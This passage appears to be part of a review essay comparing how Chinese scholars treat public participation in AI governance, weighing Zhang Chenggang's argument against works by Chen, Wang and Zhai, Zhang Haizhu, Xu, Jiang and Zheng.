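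Shang and Wang reply more directly. They think more detailed rules could overcome the failings of the East Lake project, and want governments to announce in advance how they will judge proposals. The hospital, for example, would state before the first meeting whether participants could question the purchase itself or only the setting. Where resources and confidentiality allow, officials should then answer every proposal with reasons. Officials who give reasons can still keep their decision, but participants can see whether they understood the objection, and a journalist or a higher authority can check the reasons.

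They would also include participation in the official evaluation of cities, using measures such as the share of public proposals that a government adopts. This would give local officials a motive to listen, but the share adopted is a poor measure of the public's influence. Hamburg used fewer than 4% of the sites its residents proposed, yet it explained itself far better than Wuhan did. An organisation could also raise its score by consulting the public only on harmless questions, as the hospital might if it asked patients about waiting-room chairs.

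## How have Chinese journals received the argument?

There is little sign that other scholars have taken up Zhang Chenggang's argument. The only clear citation of the 2019 article is in Zhang's own 2024 paper with Pan Lu. Other Chinese authors have written about what the public should do in governing AI, or science and technology in general, and several agree with parts of Zhang's case. They seem to have reached these views independently, and most leave the final decision to researchers, companies or the government.

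### Who cites Zhang?

Zhang and Pan cite Zhang's earlier work, which is normal but isn't evidence of what anyone else thinks. Other authors may also have cited one of the papers, so a single citation is only a minimum.

The articles closest to Zhang Chenggang's subject cite neither of Zhang's papers. *Experimentalist Governance* (Xu Lei, 2026) cites 44 works, including one from each of the two journals that published Zhang. It gives a source for the part that government should play in governing AI, another for companies and another for research institutes, but none for the public, where either of Zhang's papers would have fitted. In *Publicity of Algorithms and Its Realization in Algorithmic Governance* (2023), Zhang Haizhu argues at length for public participation, relying on foreign writers such as the American political theorist Langdon Winner. Jiang Xiaojuan does not cite Zhang Chenggang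 either. Nor does *Social order in age of artificial intelligence* (Zheng Yongnian, 2025), which appeared in the same *Bulletin* as Zhang Chenggang's 2024 paper only five months later. Zheng's omission is the least significant, since that article has nine references and none of them is to a Chinese journal article.

A missing citation doesn't show that an author rejected the argument. The 2019 article is very short, and these authors could have taken the idea from official doctrine, which already gave the public a part in social governance. Wang Jichao and Zhai Xiaomei finished revising their article on public participation in February 2024, nine months before Zhang and Pan's appeared, so they can hardly have taken their view from it.

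### Duties or rights?

*Discussion on the Public Ethical Responsibility of Developing AI* (Chen Shiwei, 2024) is the nearest match to Zhang's 2019 title. Chen counts the public among AI's stakeholders and lists its responsibilities: to use AI according to the operating rules, not to repurpose it at will, to protect it, to contribute data and to seek compensation. Seeking compensation is a strange duty, because it is normally a right. Perhaps Chen means that people harmed by AI should pursue a remedy and not keep quiet.

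A user could fulfil every duty on this list without having a say in any decision. Chen wants the public to contribute to AI's development, but the word "responsible" also describes an obedient user quite well. Zhang's "active responsibility" could come to mean the same thing. The difference is that Zhang and Pan want many parties to help make the ethical rules, so Zhang could reply that someone who only follows other people's rules is still passively responsible. This reply is an inference from the contrast in the 2019 title, as Zhang has not published an answer to Chen.

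Wang and Zhai, who work in medicine and public health in Beijing, are much closer to Zhang. In their abstract they call the public an agent (行动主体) in the ethical governance of science and technology, and they think public bodies and all participants build its ethical principles together. This is very nearly what Zhang and Pan mean by participatory norms, although Wang and Zhai write about all of science, not just AI.

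Wang and Zhai are also clearer about what participation is for. They say it should serve at least five values: science, well-being, justice, respect and benefit. New knowledge should have public support, for example, and people who take part in research should get a fair return. To respect citizens' rights, researchers must hear the public's opinions and accept its supervision. These reasons give Wang and Zhai an advantage over Zhang, who struggles to get from "AI affects you" to "you share responsibility for AI". On their account, people can claim a voice as a matter of justice, without first accepting any responsibility. Zhang could easily adopt this reasoning, because the 2024 abstract already mentions a balance of rights among the parties.

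The disagreement is about who decides whether the public can participate. Wang and Zhai make researchers and their organisations responsible for inviting the public or accepting its requests. They argue that the form of participation must be proportionate to its purpose, and that researchers have no moral duty to support every form unconditionally. This is sensible up to a point, since a laboratory cannot hold a public meeting about each routine test. But it also lets researchers and their organisations decide how much the public supervises them.

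They also accept that the public sometimes has no legal right to take part, or no clear channel. Where it does have the right, they want clear and open procedures. Zhang asked for a channel in 2019. Zhang and Pan recommend legislation that could create the missing right, though they do not promise this in their abstract.

Wang and Zhai set five tests for good participation: suitable goals, fair choice of representatives, an appropriate format, an open process and effective results. Until China has a culture of active participation, they want organisers to choose the representatives deliberately. That would stop the loudest volunteers from filling every seat, but organisers could also use it to pick agreeable people. They judge effectiveness by the goals of the activity, so a meeting meant to reassure people could pass that test without changing anything.

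### Before the system exists, or during a trial?

Zhang Haizhu gives the most detailed answer to when citizens should speak, a question that Zhang and Pan leave open in their abstract. The article is about algorithms that public bodies use. Most agencies cannot build these themselves, so they buy them from companies. The companies may then run the algorithms day to day and become what Zhang Haizhu, borrowing another scholar's term, calls "shadow bureaucrats". Officials may welcome this arrangement because they can blame the algorithm for a bad decision.

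Zhang Haizhu thinks that checking such a system after it is running is too late, and that many parties should take part at every stage of the design. At the start, they would ask whether the problem needs an algorithm. The patients in the earlier hospital example could have asked for more nurses before anyone had bought triage software. Next they would weigh accuracy against fairness and choose between definitions of fairness. They would then check whether the programmers had translated those goals correctly into code, help to collect and label the data, and report problems once the system was in use.

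Both Zhangs think technical experts should not settle these matters alone. The 2019 title starts from the public's responsibility. Zhang Haizhu starts instead from the public's weakness, arguing that people now mostly supply data passively and need enforceable rights over it before they can take part properly. Zhang Haizhu would also have the government lead the design of public algorithms, with the media, civic groups, social scientists, front-line officials and ordinary users involved.

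Zhang Haizhu admits that lay people struggle to understand algorithms and that broad participation in design could easily remain a "radical fantasy". But Zhang Haizhu responds that people learn about algorithms by living with them, and that such participation already happens. Examples include citizens' juries in Britain, in which a small group discusses how a public service uses an algorithm, and a 2022 meeting in Shanghai where food delivery riders discussed the platforms' algorithms.

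The Shanghai case is weaker than it looks because central government bodies had already told platforms in July 2021 to "take the middle" (算法取中), which means setting moderate targets for riders rather than the strictest the algorithm can find. Zhang Haizhu presents the principle as a result of this kind of consultation. The riders may have influenced how platforms applied it, but they did not invent it at that meeting.

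Xu would involve the public mainly through trials. Under "experimentalist governance", officials set broad goals, companies and localities try out ways of meeting them, and everyone revises the rules based on the results. Zhang and Pan recommend piloting regulations in a sandbox, so the two proposals overlap considerably, and Xu adds safeguards missing from the 2024 abstract. Organisers would hold hearings before a trial. During the trial, people could lodge objections and could leave at any time without giving a reason. A high-risk trial would need their separate or written consent. Afterwards, an outside body would assess how far the trial had respected their rights.

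These measures do protect people, but they protect them more than they empower them. In Xu's division of labour, the government coordinates, companies lead, research institutes support and the public participates. The company and the government agree on the sandbox plan between themselves. Xu calls the public a judge of the results but gives it no vote on whether a trial should continue. Xu also wants publicity about trials to increase the public's acceptance of AI and trust in the technology, which is an awkward aim if the public is supposed to judge the results.

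Xu acknowledges that ordinary people lack the expertise and the channels to help design or supervise a trial, that some have no direct interest in it, and that those who do take part have too little weight to affect decisions. The examples support this, since Xu describes driverless cars, hospital software, financial services and a system in Hangzhou's Yuhang district that has processed more than 370,000 incidents, but no case in which an objection from the public changed a trial.

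The conflict over liability is sharper. To encourage companies to experiment, Xu would exempt them from liability for some of the harm that trials cause. In trials that put a product into wider use, the exemption would cover only slight damage due to the technology's inherent limits, and never deliberate or grossly negligent conduct. A company would also have to file a risk assessment, carry out its safety plan and report regularly. Xu does not explain who would compensate people for the slight damage. Zhang and Pan's sharing of responsibility would serve the public badly if the public's share was to bear that damage. They could answer that people who bear the risks of a trial should help decide when a company is excused, but this is an inference, and they do not make the point in their abstract.

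### Can people simply leave?

Jiang relies less on formal participation and more on pressure from users. Various organisations issued at least 200 sets of AI principles between 2016 and mid-2022, and Jiang thinks governments have turned few of them into action. Jiang instead proposes "distributed governance", in which companies and other groups that already agree on a set of rules form voluntary communities to follow them. Members use technical means, such as shared safety tests, to check that they can trust each other. Jiang would keep central control to deal with serious problems, enforce transparency and protect people who lose out.

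Like Zhang, Jiang insists that only the public can decide whether the development of a technology is acceptable to society. But the communities in Jiang's examples consist mostly of companies and technical bodies, such as the 16 Chinese firms that reported on their AI safety commitments in July 2025. The public influences these communities from outside, as customers and critics.

This can work quickly. In early 2025 the user agreement for Yuanbao, an AI assistant from the Chinese internet company Tencent, claimed a permanent and irrevocable licence over whatever people uploaded or generated. Users protested, and some called for a boycott. Tencent revised the terms three times between 1 and 5 March, and ended by apologising and promising that by default it would not use people's content to improve its models. According to Jiang, the government said nothing throughout.

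So scattered users can change a company's rules without a committee seat or a consultation. But the conditions were unusually good. Anyone could read the offending clause, it affected the people complaining, and they could easily switch to a competitor. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software has none of these advantages. Neither does anyone subject to a government algorithm, which, as Zhang Haizhu points out, people cannot escape by going elsewhere. Zhang Chenggang's case for a regular channel is strongest where leaving is impossible, and Jiang's evidence does little to weaken it there.

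Jiang also argues that participatory norms face a difficulty because people now know much more about what they would lose under each rule, and so are less willing to accept it for the sake of a general benefit. Jiang's communities avoid the problem by admitting only those who agree. Zhang and Pan want diverse parties to make rules together, so platforms and delivery riders, for example, would have to agree. Zhang and Pan might answer that their assessment system changes over time, so the parties need only agree for now. They do not say this, and it would not help much if the parties could not agree on a first version.

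### Should government come first?

Zheng's view is furthest from Zhang's, though both think ordinary users are weak. Zheng calls the mental damage from misusing AI tools "artificial ignorance" (人工智残) and says heavier use makes it worse. In Zheng's account, online celebrities exploit isolated users for profit, and AI is becoming the sheepdog that herds those users.

Zheng draws on novels, political theory and general observation for this, cites no study that measures the harm, and describes the discussion as preliminary. The image of the flock is little evidence that the public cannot judge AI, and Tencent's users, who read the small print, are a counterexample.

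Zheng's remedies follow from this image. They are stronger government responsibility, tighter control of platforms, more monitoring of irrational speech online, and education that teaches people to reason. Zheng argues that because private companies pursue private interests, the government is the better guardian of the public interest, despite its mistakes. Zheng recognizes the danger that officials will police opinions selectively, and asks them to restrain themselves. But an official might also class an angry complaint about an AI system as irrational, and Zheng gives nobody outside government the job of checking such decisions.

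Zhang and Pan also recommend education, but as one measure among several and not as a condition for taking part. They could add, though this too is an inference, that participation reduces the isolation that worries Zheng, because it brings people together to question an engineer and argue with each other. Having the authorities monitor people's posts does not make those people less isolated.

Zheng leaves open a larger role for the public in the future. Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher, defended a strong sovereign, or "Leviathan", as the cure for disorder. Zheng suggests that the online world may first need its own Leviathan and can become democratic later, but does not say how anyone would know when to make that change.
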